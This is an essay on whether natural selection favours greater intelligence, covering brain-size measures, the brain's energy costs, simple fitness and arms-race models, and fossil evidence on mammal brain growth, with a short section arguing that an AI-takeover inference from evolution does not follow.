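# Does natural selection favour greater intelligence, or smaller and cheaper minds?

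## What the question means and what selection can act on

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common in a population because individuals with them leave more offspring than others do. People have long disagreed about whether it favours greater intelligence, the ability to learn, remember and solve problems flexibly. One view is that selection keeps raising intelligence because cleverer animals usually outcompete duller ones, so minds get bigger given enough time. The opposing view is that selection often favours less intelligence, because brains use a lot of energy, many ways of life need little thought, and an animal that turns the same food into eggs or muscle may leave more descendants than a cleverer one.

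Each side can cite real animals as evidence. The Marsh–Lartet rule, an old generalisation, holds that mammal brains have grown over time relative to their bodies. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, tested the rule on 1,504 species and found the trend in only three orders: rodents, carnivores and, most strongly, primates. Other orders, such as bats, did not show it.

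### How selection works

All living things produce more young than can survive. Gregory (2009), in *Understanding Natural Selection*, gives the example of a single *E. coli* bacterium that divides every half hour. If all its descendants lived, they would outweigh the Earth in less than a week, but hunger, predators and infection kill many of them. Which ones survive depends partly on luck and partly on inherited differences.

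The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 statement of what natural selection requires. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well individuals survive and reproduce, and parents and offspring must resemble each other in this. In Charles Darwin's example, long-legged wolves catch more prey, starve less often and have long-legged cubs, so long legs spread. Mutation produces the variation, and it is random with respect to what would be useful.

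A larger brain could spread in the same way. Brains vary, and the variation passes to offspring. Biologists measure this as heritability, the share of a trait's variation that genetic differences account for, from 0 to 1. Gonda, Herczeg and Merilä (2013), in *Evolutionary ecology of intraspecific brain size variation*, report estimates of 0.66 to 0.97 for gross brain anatomy in humans, 0.67 to 0.86 for brain measures in baboons, and 0.49 to 0.63 for brain weight and forebrain volume in zebra finches. Selection could therefore increase or decrease brain size fairly fast. Gonda and colleagues find the high figures puzzling. Traits that matter a lot for reproduction usually have low heritability, because selection has already removed the worse variants. If a bigger brain were always better, one might expect less variation to remain, but this is at most a hint, since other things can maintain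 variation.

Researchers still dispute whether larger-brained animals leave more young, which is a question about fitness. Fitness is how many descendants a heritable variant leaves compared with its rivals in a given environment, and it has little to do with strength or health. The slogan "survival of the fittest" puts too much emphasis on survival. Gregory points out that a trait that lengthens life has no evolutionary importance unless it also affects reproduction, and that a trait that raises reproduction can spread even if it shortens life.

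Selection always acts on differences between rivals alive at the same time. A brain whose benefits would outweigh its drawbacks only in the next ice age therefore cannot spread before then.

Selection also need not push a trait in one direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a standard model of a gene that comes in two versions, A and a:

p′ = (Dp² + Hpq) / (Dp² + 2Hpq + Rq²)

Here p is the share of A among all copies of the gene, q is the share of a, and p′ is the share of A one generation later. D, H and R are the fitnesses of animals with two copies of A, one of each, and two of a. In this invented example, each copy of A makes the brain a little larger. If D, H and R are 1.10, 1.05 and 1.00, A rises from 10% to 10.4% in one generation and keeps rising towards 100%. If they are 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9 instead, so that animals with medium-sized brains do best, A rises from 10% to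 10.8% but falls from 90% to 89.2%, and from either starting point it eventually settles at 50%. After that, selection continues in every generation, but the average brain size stays the same.

### Better in a niche

A niche is the set of conditions, food and competitors to which a population is adapted, and a trait can only be better in a particular niche. *Understanding Natural Selection* gives the example of dark animals, which survive better in one environment but could survive worse in another.

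The same logic applies to brains. Black-capped chickadees hide food and have to find it again. Gonda and colleagues describe work on wild populations in which birds from harsher places have a larger hippocampus, a brain region used in memory, with more neurons. Migration seems to favour smaller brains. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022) write in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses* that many ornithologists think migratory birds have smaller brains than birds that stay put, because long flights leave too little energy for a large one. It would be odd to call either kind of bird more advanced, since each has a brain at least roughly suited to where it lives.

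### What researchers measure in place of intelligence

Researchers can't test the intelligence of extinct species, and giving the same fair test to a thousand living species is hardly easier. So most of the evidence is about brains, and the conclusions depend a good deal on which measurement researchers choose.

Brain mass is the simplest measure, but larger bodies come with larger brains. An African elephant's brain weighs about 4.9 kg and a human's about 1.35 kg. Brain mass also has an ugly history. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes how the nineteenth-century anatomist Paul Broca ranked ethnic groups, the sexes and the professions by brain weight, and wrongly concluded that "distinguished" white European men were the most intelligent.

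Dividing brain weight by body weight overcorrects for body size. A shrew's brain is about a tenth of its body weight, according to figures in *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures*, while a human's is about a fiftieth.

The usual remedy is relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain with the brain one would expect in an animal that heavy. The expectation comes from an allometric formula, meaning one that relates the size of a part to the size of the whole:

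brain = k × (body mass)^b

Because b is less than 1, brain weight rises more slowly than body weight. The neuroscientist Harry Jerison's version of the formula sets k at 0.12 and b at 2/3, with both weights in grams, and *The Brain of the Domestic Bos taurus* applies it to cattle. An animal eight times heavier than another is then expected to have a brain four times heavier. The encephalization quotient, or EQ, is an animal's actual brain weight divided by its expected brain weight.

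For a 46 kg chimpanzee, raising 46,000 g to the power 2/3 gives about 1,284, and multiplying that by 0.12 gives an expected brain weight of 154 g. The real brain weighs 382 g, so the quotient is 2.48, meaning the brain is about two and a half times as heavy as expected for the animal's body weight. The weights here and below come from *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)*.

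| Animal | Body (kg) | Brain (g) | Expected brain (g) | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70 | 1,350 | 204 | 6.62 |
| Chimpanzee | 46 | 382 | 154 | 2.48 |
| Rhesus macaque | 7.8 | 88 | 47 | 1.86 |
| Sheep | 50 | 130 | 163 | 0.80 |
| Domestic pig | 149 | 133 | 337 | 0.39 |

The order looks sensible, which is much of the measure's appeal. But the same work on pigs gives one-day-old piglets a quotient of 2.42, level with the chimpanzee, and adults 0.38. The quotient falls because pigs' bodies outgrow their brains, not because pigs become less intelligent. Anything else that changes body weight, such as breeding for meat, will shift it too.

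The result also depends on the exponent. Biologists have argued for 2/3, because brains scale with the body's surface area, and for 3/4, because they scale with metabolism. The chimpanzee's quotient is a third higher than the macaque's with an exponent of 2/3, but only about 15% higher with 3/4.

Both camps may be wrong, because the formula gives a straight line on logarithmic axes, while Venditti and colleagues found a curve, with brain size rising less steeply as mammals get heavier. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, then found much the same curve across 4,679 species, including insects and fish. The difference matters most for very large and very small animals. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 7.8 kg. The straight line predicts about 12 kg, which makes the brain seem a third too small, while the curve predicts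 about 7 kg, which makes it slightly larger than expected. Older rankings of animals at either extreme are therefore somewhat suspect.

Researchers also disagree about whether a high quotient means that the brain grew or that the body recently shrank. *Why big brains?* cites evidence that carnivore brains lag behind changes in body size. Venditti and colleagues reply that such lags are an artefact of fitting a straight line to a curve.

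Even a correct figure for relative brain size would not show how it relates to thinking. Healy (2022), in *Adding the neuro to cognition*, notes that regions such as the hypothalamus and the motor cortex add to total brain size but do little of what people usually call cognition. According to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, the encephalisation quotients of capuchin monkeys and gorillas do not match their cognitive abilities.

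Counting neurons is more informative than weighing brains, since brains of equal weight can hold very different numbers of them. But the count is still an imperfect guide to intelligence. The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has more neurons in its neocortex (the folded outer layer of a mammal's brain) than humans have. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* disputes the assumption behind such counts that the "higher" parts of the brain are general-purpose computers, separable from the senses and muscles, and that species differ mainly in computing capacity.

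Learning tests measure behaviour directly, for example by timing how long an animal takes to learn which colour hides food or how to get round a barrier. But an animal can also fail because it is frightened or not hungry, or because its paws don't suit the apparatus. Comparisons are most reliable between close relatives with similar bodies and senses, and Hooper and colleagues recommend that the field move towards these.

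They have good reason to. Using data on crows and their relatives, they asked which ways of life go with large brains. When they measured how changeable an environment was by its temperature swings, resident species had larger brains than nomadic ones and the environment made no difference. When they used a broader index that included snow cover and differences between years, movement made no difference and species in changeable environments had larger brains. The broader index also cut the sample from 59 species to 46, which may explain some of the reversal, but a conclusion that reverses so easily is weak. A single correlation between brain size and a way of life should count for little until other data and models support it.

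### Two kinds of robustness

Individual robustness is an individual's ability to survive changed or harsh conditions, and lineage persistence is how long a species or larger group lasts before it dies out. A trait can raise one and lower the other. People who think that selection favours intelligence often have individual robustness in mind, because they believe clever animals are hard to kill.

In a made-up example, 95% of adults in a large-brained species survive each year, but the young take so long to raise that each female adds only 0.06 grown daughters a year, so numbers grow by 1% annually. In a small-brained species, only half the adults survive each year, but each female adds 0.55 grown daughters, so numbers grow by 5%. A new disease then kills, in both species, a tenth of the adults that would otherwise have lived. A large-brained adult now has an 85.5% chance of surviving the year,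 nearly double the 45% chance of a small-brained one. Yet the large-brained species shrinks by 8.5% a year and halves in about eight years, while the small-brained species holds steady. Only data on real animals can show whether large brains really slow reproduction this much.

Selection within a population does nothing to prevent this. It acts on differences between individuals in each generation, and it can lead a whole species to specialise in a way of life that works well until conditions change. Some biologists accept that selection may also act among species, which would favour persistence directly. But there are fewer species than individual animals, and species replace one another more slowly.

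### From animals to machines

If selection keeps raising intelligence in animals, it is tempting to expect the same of artificial intelligence, and to expect machines to end up on top. Stripped down, the inference runs:

1. Natural selection favours intelligence.
2. The same selection acts on AI systems.
3. So machines must come to hold more power than humans over what happens.

Each step needs its own evidence. The claim that selection favours intelligence is about biology, and fossils, living species and breeding experiments all provide relevant evidence. It might be true of primates but false of most other animals, in which case it would be a poor general law to apply elsewhere.

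To show that selection acts on AI systems, one has to find systems that differ, copying that preserves the differences, and differences that affect which systems get copied. These conditions are at least partly met. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, observes that network designs and training methods persist and change from one research paper to the next, much as traits do down a lineage. But people still decide most of what gets copied, so the process is more like a farmer choosing seed than natural selection in the wild. Because people may well choose cheap or obedient systems over clever ones, the relevant evidence is which systems they build, keep and pay for.

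The conclusion about power would not follow even if both premises were true, because fitness is a count of descendants, and a species can have many descendants without having power over others. Wheat grows on much of the world's farmland because people keep sowing it, but that gives it no control over people. Fitness is also relative to rivals in a niche, so anyone who says that machines must displace humans has to show that the two compete for the same things, and that people will lose the power to decide which machines get made. Evidence for that has to come from how AI systems behave and who controls them.

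## Theory of how much intelligence is worth its cost

Natural selection favours a larger brain only if the brain's benefits add more descendants than its upkeep takes away. The upkeep is easier to measure, so it is the better place to start.

### The energy bill

The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight. *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022) puts its share of an adult's resting energy use at 20–25%. In *Brains and guts in human evolution*, Aiello gives 16% for a 65 kg man, so the familiar "about 20%" is a fair middle value. Her figures also show which other tissues use a lot of energy.

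| Tissue | Mass (kg) | Watts per kg | Share of resting energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.3 | 11.2 | 16% |
| Heart | 0.3 | 32.3 | 11% |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 23.3 | 8% |
| Liver | 1.4 | 12.2 | 19% |
| Gut | 1.1 | 12.2 | 15% |
| Skeletal muscle | 27.0 | 0.5 | 15% |

A kilogram of brain uses over 22 times as much energy as a kilogram of resting muscle. Most of that energy goes to electrical signalling, especially between neurons. The burden is even greater for young animals. According to Heldstab and colleagues, a growing brain sometimes uses more than half the energy a young animal eats, which slows the growth of the rest of the body.

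The body also cannot shrink its brain much to save energy when food runs out. *The corpulent phenotype* describes measurements that Marie Krieger made about a century ago on bodies wasted by hunger. The heart, liver and kidneys had lost about 40% of their mass, and the brain less than 2%. The systematic review *Brain More Resistant to Energy Restriction Than Body* found that the brain was spared most of the shrinkage in all eight studies informative enough to settle the question. These studies covered mice, rats, gazelles and humans.

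*Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* explains that interrupting the brain's energy supply does lasting harm to its development and to thinking. Body fat can't fully make up the shortfall, because the ketones the body makes from it can cover only 60–70% of the brain's needs. A species' leanest weeks may therefore limit its brain more than its average diet does. An animal that eats very well for ten months and starves for two is less able to keep a large brain than one that eats moderately all year.

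### Where the energy comes from

Aiello calculates that a human brain uses 14.6 watts, against 3.0 for the brain of an average mammal of our weight. Yet the whole human body uses about as much energy at rest as that mammal's body would, so the rest of our body must use less.

Aiello and Wheeler (1995), in *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis*, proposed that a smaller gut offsets the energy used by the larger human brain. The human brain is about 850 g heavier than expected for a primate of our size, and the gut is about 781 g lighter, or about 60% of its expected weight. At the rates in the table, the extra brain tissue uses 9.5 watts, the same amount that the smaller gut saves.

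The other organs have less room to shrink. The heart has to pump blood round the whole body, the kidneys have to concentrate urine, and the liver has to store and release the glucose that the brain uses. Muscle uses so little energy at rest that a man would have to replace 19 kg of it, or 70%, with tissue that used none to free enough energy for the brain. Gut size, by contrast, depends on diet as well as body size. Fruit, seeds and meat can be digested in a smaller gut than leaves, and in less time. So on this theory, a better diet allowed the gut to shrink, which freed energy for the brain.

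Aiello calls diet a "prime releaser" of brain growth, meaning that it removed an obstacle. The "prime mover", which made a larger brain worth having, could have been something else.

The exact 9.5-watt balance between brain and gut describes only one species. Among 18 kinds of monkeys and apes, Aiello and Wheeler found that those with relatively large brains had relatively small guts (a correlation of −0.69), but Heldstab and colleagues report that later comparisons of primates, other mammals and birds found little or no sign of this trade-off. More recent work cited by Heldstab and colleagues also makes the puzzle look smaller. It finds that resting energy use does rise with brain size across mammals, and that humans use up to 800 kilocalories a day more than other great apes. The human brain uses about 300 kilocalories a day, so extra food could have supplied some or all of its energy.

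Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik allowed for this in *The Expensive Brain* (2009), which widened the idea into the expensive-brain hypothesis. They argued that a larger brain evolves only if an animal takes in more energy, spends less on digestion, movement, growth or reproduction, or does some combination of these. A species might switch from leaves to fruit, carry less fat, have fewer young, or get help from fathers in feeding them.

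Putting less energy into reproduction to fuel a larger brain has a drawback, because selection favours traits that increase reproduction. Large-brained species mature later and have longer gaps between births. They also tend to live longer, but Heldstab and colleagues find that the longer life often doesn't make up for the slower reproduction, so the maximum population growth rate falls.

The hypothesis also predicts that intelligence should evolve more readily when it helps an animal find food than when it helps it charm a mate. Extra food replaces some of the energy the brain uses. Charming a mate does not, so it must lead to a much larger gain in offspring for selection to favour the larger brain. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* applies the same reasoning to early humans, whose more complex foraging could have provided the richer food that a larger brain required.

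The wider hypothesis is hard to refute, which is a weakness. If brains don't trade off against guts, they may trade off against fat or litter size. A biologist who checks enough traits will probably find a trade-off, so the hypothesis is most useful when biologists specify which trade-off they expect before looking for it.

### Paying more for each gain

The energy that nervous tissue uses also rises faster than its performance, at least in the cells where biologists have measured both. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, studied light-sensing cells in the eyes of four fly species. They recorded the voltage inside a cell under a flickering light and calculated how much information the cell passed on, in bits per second. From the voltage and the cell's electrical resistance, they estimated how much energy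 it used to pump charged atoms back across its membrane.

In bright light, cells of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* carried about 200 bits a second, and those of the larger blowfly and flesh fly carried about 1,000. The larger flies' cells therefore carried five times the information but used about 25 times the energy. A line fitted through all four species rises more gently, with energy use growing as performance to the power 1.7, so doubling performance would multiply energy use by about 3.2. Niven and colleagues call this exponent preliminary, and it rests on only four data points.

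High-performance light-sensing cells use a lot of energy even when they carry little information. At the same information rate, a blowfly's cell used about ten times as much energy per bit as a fruit fly's. In complete darkness, the cells still used about a fifth of the energy they used in daylight, and in a blowfly this accounts for about 2% of the resting insect's energy use. Selection should therefore reduce any capacity that an animal rarely uses. Male blowflies seem to fit this prediction, since their forward-facing cells, which have the sharpest lenses, carry more information than those facing sideways or backwards.

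The bits per second that a light-sensing cell transmits are not a measure of intelligence. The energy figures come from a model of the cell membrane, although the blowfly figure agrees well with one that other researchers calculated from the retina's oxygen use. Niven and colleagues expect something similar in other neurons, because responding faster or more reliably generally requires more charged atoms to flow across a neuron's membrane, and pumping them back takes energy. The physics is plausible, but the way cells are arranged in a whole brain could still save energy.

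Parts of the human brain also differ in how much energy they use. Castrillon, Epp and colleagues (2023), in *An energy costly architecture of neuromodulators for human brain evolution and cognition*, scanned 30 people at rest. They measured how much glucose each of thousands of points in the cortex used and how closely its activity tracked activity elsewhere. Better-connected points used more glucose. The regions that used more than their connections would predict were mainly in the fronto-parietal networks, which take part in attention and planning. Signalling there used up to 67% more energy than in the networks for sensing and movement.

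The regions that are most enlarged in humans compared with chimpanzees tended to use more energy, but the correlation was only 0.30. The brain as a whole used about as much glucose as expected for a mammal's brain of that size. It seems fairly safe to say that connections use energy, but which regions use the most energy for them depends on the method. In *Network-specific metabolic cost of functional connectivity in the human brain*, Tüchler, Falb and colleagues (2026) measured how glucose use changes with connectivity within each network. The energy use associated with connectivity was highest in the default mode network, which is most active when the mind wanders, intermediate in the network for touch and movement, and lowest in fronto-temporal networks.

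### The best size of brain

A simple model shows what costs like these do to selection. It is only an illustration, and its numbers describe no real animal. Let x be the amount that an animal invests in its brain, beyond the minimum it needs to run its body, and let

fitness = a ln(1 + x) − cx

The first term is the benefit. The logarithm makes each extra unit of brain worth less than the one before, and a sets how much intelligence is worth in that animal's niche. The second term is the cost, at c per unit. Fitness is highest where a little more brain brings in exactly what it costs, which is where a/(1 + x) = c. The best investment is therefore

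x = a/c − 1

With a = 10 and c = 2, the best investment is 4. Going from 3 to 4 adds 2.2 in benefit for 2 in cost, while going from 4 to 5 would add only 1.8 in benefit for the same cost. An animal that invested 8 would be more intelligent but less fit, with a fitness of 6.0 instead of 8.1. If c doubles to 4, perhaps because food is harder to find, the best investment falls to 1.5. If c is 10 or more, the best investment is zero, because even the smallest investment costs at least as much as it adds in benefit.

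The straight-line cost probably understates the cost of large brains. If the cost rose as x to the power 1.7, as it seems to in the flies' eyes, the best investment at a = 10 and c = 2 would be about 1.4 instead of 4.

The best investment in intelligence depends only on the ratio of benefit to cost, a/c, so halving the benefit has the same effect as doubling the cost. A biologist therefore can't tell from a small brain alone whether the animal has little use for intelligence or whether more of it would cost too much. Isler and van Schaik, in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, lean towards the second explanation for primates. They suggest that if nearly every primate would gain from being cleverer, most of the differences in brain size may come from how well each species avoids the costs.

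In this model, selection favours more investment in brains only up to the best level, then keeps the population there until a or c changes. A lasting rise in intelligence would therefore require the benefit to keep growing or the cost to keep falling. Theorists have looked mainly at the benefit.

### When learning pays

The benefit of intelligence depends partly on how much there is to learn. If an animal's surroundings never change, inborn habits work well and use few resources. Learning is useful only when the surroundings change, but the past must still be a guide to the near future, because an animal can learn only from the past.

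In another invented example, berries are red or blue, and only one colour is safe each day. An animal scores 1 on a day it picks the safe colour and 0 otherwise. A fixed animal is born to eat whichever colour has been safe more often over many generations. A learner eats the colour that was safe yesterday, but loses 0.1 points a day to the brain this requires.

| How the safe colour changes | Fixed animal | Learner |
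|---|---|---|
| Red is always safe | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| A coin toss decides every day | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Each colour is safe half the time, and 90% of days match the day before | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Red is safe 85% of the time, and 90% of days match the day before | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Learning does worse than the inborn habit in the unchanging world and in the random one. It does much better when the safe colour comes in long runs and neither colour is better overall. In the last row, yesterday is a good guide, but learning still does worse because the inborn habit is almost as good and avoids the cost of learning. In this example, learning is worthwhile only if yesterday's answer is right more often than the best fixed answer, by a margin larger than the cost of learning. So a world that changes more doesn't necessarily favour more intelligence.

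Real learners also need time. Heldstab and colleagues found that infants of large-brained primates take longer to master hand and finger movements, largely because they start later. A long period of learning makes much more sense for an animal that will probably live for decades than for a small one that a predator will probably eat within the year, however clever it is. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that this may keep brains small in many small-bodied species.

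### Arms races

Rivals can also change the benefit of intelligence, even when the climate and food supply stay the same. In an arms race, the best level of intelligence for each side depends on how intelligent its rivals are. If they get cleverer, an animal may have to get cleverer just to keep up.

Biologists make this argument for brains in two main forms. One is the Red Queen argument, named after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Predators, prey, parasites and competitors all keep evolving, so a species that doesn't evolve too falls behind. If clever foxes catch all but the cleverest rabbits, the next generation will be harder to catch, and only the cleverer foxes will eat well.

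According to the social-brain hypothesis, larger brains evolved because life in large, stable groups or close pairs is mentally demanding. An animal's rivals are members of its own group, and it gains by remembering who helped whom and guessing what the others will do next. As they all get better at this, it becomes harder to stay ahead.

A computer simulation suggests that such a race can start. *Does it pay to be clever?* (Freiberger, 2012) describes the simulation, in which Luke McNally, Sam Brown and Andrew Jackson had small artificial neural networks play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game two players choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 6 points, and if both refuse, each gets 2. If only one refuses, that player gets 7 and the other gets 1. Refusing always scores higher in a single round, but when the same players meet repeatedly, a player can score more by cooperating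 with those who have cooperated before.

The simplest networks always made the same choice, while more complex ones could take past rounds into account. Networks with higher scores, after a penalty for complexity, left more offspring. The researchers found that selection for more complex networks was strongest just as cooperation began to spread. An arms race followed, in which networks evolved forgiving, patient and deceitful strategies.

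The simulation makes the social-brain hypothesis more credible as a mechanism, but it doesn't show how often that mechanism has enlarged the brains of real animals. The networks only played a game that rewards memory, and they couldn't get ahead by running faster or eating different food, so it isn't very surprising that memory helped them. Among real animals, group size correlates with brain size in some lineages but not, for example, in the great apes. Heldstab and colleagues think the brain's energy needs explain this mixed record, because outwitting a companion often brings in no extra food to fuel the brain.

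A second model, again only an illustration, shows how much depends on cost:

payoff = 8/(1 + exp(−(x − y))) − cx

Here x is an animal's investment in its brain, y is its rivals' investment, and the first term is the animal's expected winnings from a prize worth 8. Equal rivals can expect to win 4 each, while an animal that out-invests its rivals by 2 can expect about 7. When x = y, extra investment adds to the expected winnings at a rate of 2 per unit and subtracts c per unit, so the payoff changes at a rate of 2 − c.

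If the cost c is 1, an animal with a slightly larger brain than its neighbours does better than they do, however large everyone's brain already is, so brains keep growing. If c is 3, an animal with a slightly smaller brain does better and brains shrink, even though the contest between the animals is the same. A species with rich food and few other demands on its energy might therefore evolve a larger brain while a close relative in a poorer habitat evolves a smaller one.

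Escalation leaves the animals worse off. Each gets 4 if none of them invests in a larger brain, but only 1 if they all invest 3, because the prize they share is no bigger. A population can therefore evolve larger brains and raise fewer young as a result.

A population that invests heavily in intelligence can also become open to invasion by animals that invest little. Suppose c = 1 and one animal invests nothing. When its rivals invest 3, it gets 0.4 and they get 1.0. Once they invest more than about 3.8, it does better than they do. It wins almost nothing, but by then their brains use up nearly all of what they win.

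The outcome depends on which kinds of animal are present. Suppose there are three kinds, which invest 0, 2 and 4 and meet at random. The table gives the payoff to the animal on the left when c = 1.

| Own investment | Rival invests 0 | Rival invests 2 | Rival invests 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

When only two of the three kinds are present, animals that invest 2 replace those that invest 0, those that invest 4 replace those that invest 2, and those that invest 0 replace those that invest 4, as in rock-paper-scissors. With all three present, they do equally well when about 47% of the animals invest nothing, 6% invest 2 and 47% invest 4. The shares tend to cycle around that mix without settling on it. Large and minimal brains can therefore coexist in the same contest, and adding more kinds of animal would change the numbers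 without ruling this out.

Real animals can also stop competing on intelligence. Rabbits can respond to cleverer foxes with sharper hearing, deeper burrows or larger litters. The Red Queen argument gives a reason for species to keep changing, but it implies larger brains only where thinking is the best available response to rivals. The social-brain hypothesis requires that animals meet the same companions repeatedly and that social success bring enough extra offspring to outweigh the disadvantages of a larger brain.

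Both arguments also depend on that cost staying manageable as brains grow, and the evidence from flies gives some reason to doubt that it does. If the cost in the second model is x to the power 1.7 instead of x, escalation stops at an investment of about 1.3. Animals at that level still do better than one that invests nothing, but none would gain from a larger brain.

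## Fossil evidence on whether brains have grown, and why

If the theory is right, selection enlarges a brain only until the drawbacks of further growth outweigh the benefits. Fossils can show whether mammal brains kept growing over tens of millions of years. They are less useful for showing why, because average brain size can increase even when bigger brains have no advantage.

### Reading a brain from a skull

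Brain tissue doesn't fossilise, but a mammal's brain nearly fills its skull, so the cavity preserves the brain's size and rough shape. Researchers scan the skull with X-rays and build a digital model of the cavity, called an endocast. The cavity is slightly larger than the brain because it also holds membranes, blood vessels and fluid. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) uses a conversion formula in which the cavity is about 5% larger than a 10 g brain and about 16% larger than a 1 kg brain.

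An endocast also shows the outlines of some brain regions, such as the neocortex and the olfactory bulbs, which handle smell. It doesn't show how many neurons the brain had or how they were connected.

Body weight is usually less certain than brain size. Palaeontologists estimate it from the size of bones, using formulas fitted to living animals, and any error carries over into relative brain size. If brain size is expected to scale with body weight to the power of 2/3, an estimate of twice the true weight makes the expected brain size 59% too large and the encephalization quotient 37% too low.

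Good skulls can also be scarce. *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* notes that most accounts of how whale brains changed in the Eocene (56 to 34 million years ago) rest on five or six specimens, mostly from one family.

### How an average can rise by chance

Suppose that every lineage, or line of descent, starts with the smallest brain that can run a body. In each period its brain grows by one step or shrinks by one step, with equal chances. A lineage already at the minimum can't shrink, so it grows instead. After n steps, the average distance from the minimum is about

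√(2n/π)

The average distance from the minimum is 8 steps after 100 periods and 80 after 10,000. By then, the largest-brained of a thousand lineages would typically be more than 300 steps from the minimum. Anyone who looked only at the average or the largest brain would see growth throughout, even though every lineage away from the minimum was always as likely to shrink as to grow.

Biologists call this a passive trend, a rise that comes from random spread away from a lower limit. *Evolutionary Trends*, an overview in the journal *Evolution: Education and Outreach*, describes the same process for body size. Selection might still cause every step in a passive trend, favouring larger brains in one place and smaller ones in another, as long as the increases and decreases roughly balance.

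In a driven trend, increases are more frequent or more successful than decreases across lineages. If a lineage's chance of growing in each period were 55% instead of 50%, the average lineage would be about 1,000 steps above the minimum after 10,000 periods.

The biologist Daniel McShea drew this distinction in 1994 and used the supposed rise of intelligence in primates to show why it matters. If the rise is driven, one can reasonably expect it to continue, but if it is passive, a primate species far above the minimum is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it. Stephen Jay Gould made a similar argument for general readers in *Full House* (1996), warning them not to infer too much from a change in an average.

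### Telling the two apart

The simplest test McShea proposed is to check whether the minimum rises. In the random walk above, a few of the thousand lineages would still be at the minimum after 10,000 periods. If the chance of growth were 55%, even the smallest-brained lineage would typically be more than 600 steps above that minimum. A rising minimum is therefore good evidence of a driven trend, and an unchanged one suggests a passive trend. Neither is proof, since a trend can be driven in some lineages while others stay at the minimum.

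The minimum size of mammal brains can't have risen much in absolute terms. The earliest mammals were small-brained, shrew-like animals. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, living mammals range from the Etruscan pygmy shrew, with a brain of less than 0.1 g, to whales with brains of more than 9 kg. This looks like a passive trend, in which brain sizes spread upward from a roughly fixed minimum, but it may only reflect the spread of body sizes.

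A more powerful test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts how often the trait rose or fell. *Evolutionary Trends* points out that if the ancestor is close to the minimum, its descendants will probably be higher whichever kind of trend is at work. The comparison is informative when the ancestor is in the middle of the range, because the trait could have risen or fallen in its descendants.

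Comparing only the first and last members of a group can be misleading, as it is with horses. The palaeontologist Bruce MacFadden found that horses stayed between about 10 and 50 kg for their first 35 million years. After that, some lineages grew, others stayed about the same and some shrank. Only large horses happen to be alive today, so comparing them with the small early ones suggests a steady increase in size. Comparing a human with an early primate carries the same risk.

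The remaining test uses the distribution of values among the species in a group. Both kinds of trend can leave many species with low values and a long tail of species with high ones. If the trend is passive, only the lower limit causes this lopsidedness, so a subgroup far above the limit should be spread evenly around its own average, whereas if the trend is driven, the subgroup should be lopsided too. *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (Wang 2001) used this idea to split a trend into driven and passive parts, and applied the method to the body size of fossil rodents and the muscles of brachiopods (shelled sea animals).

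*Evolutionary Trends* explains that a group as a whole can show a passive trend while each branch within it has a driven one, some upwards and some downwards. So the kind of trend found across all mammals need not be the kind found in primates.

### Bodies grew first

The Marsh–Lartet rule is named after Édouard Lartet and Othniel Marsh, who published on fossil brains in 1868 and 1874. For most of the time since, researchers had few skulls from the Paleocene, the ten million years after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. That extinction killed all the dinosaurs except birds, and mammals spread into the empty niches. If mammals took over because they were more intelligent, their skulls from this period should show it.

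For *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022) made 34 new scans, half of Paleocene animals and half of Eocene ones. The scans included newly discovered skulls from New Mexico and Colorado. According to SABC News, the whole sample for the two periods was 28 Paleocene and 96 Eocene specimens. The researchers also had data on mammals from the age of dinosaurs.

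Mammals' brains got bigger in the Paleocene, but their bodies grew faster, so relative brain size fell below its level in the age of dinosaurs. It rose well above that level only in the Eocene. Much of this later growth was in the neocortex and in the petrosal lobules, small parts of the brain that help control eye movements. The olfactory bulbs became a smaller part of the brain. Bertrand and colleagues found the same pattern when they used other estimates of body weight and other versions of the family tree.

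Large bodies may have been more useful to mammals than large brains while there were empty niches to fill. Once ecosystems had filled up, competition may have favoured sharper senses and a larger neocortex. In the Paleocene, meat-eaters and omnivores had about the same brain size relative to body size as plant-eaters. In the Eocene, all three groups had larger relative brain sizes than before, but those of meat-eaters and omnivores were larger than those of plant-eaters.

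This is roughly what the arms-race argument predicts, but the skulls show only the timing, not how hard animals were competing. Other things also changed over the same millions of years.

Eocene fossils give some support to the idea that competition favoured larger brains. Early members of modern orders, such as the first horses and primates, lived alongside archaic mammals that belonged to no living order. The two groups did not differ significantly in body weight, but the modern orders had relatively larger brains, and the archaic groups eventually died out. Larger brains may have helped the modern orders outcompete the archaic mammals, but the two groups also differed in other ways that could explain the outcome.

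The curve that Venditti and colleagues found gives more reason to doubt the Paleocene dip. Paleocene mammals were getting heavier, so fitting a straight line could make their brains look too small for their bodies, and part of the dip might be an artefact. This objection hardly applies to the contrast within the Eocene, because the two sets of animals weighed about the same.

### Did brains grow, or did bodies shrink?

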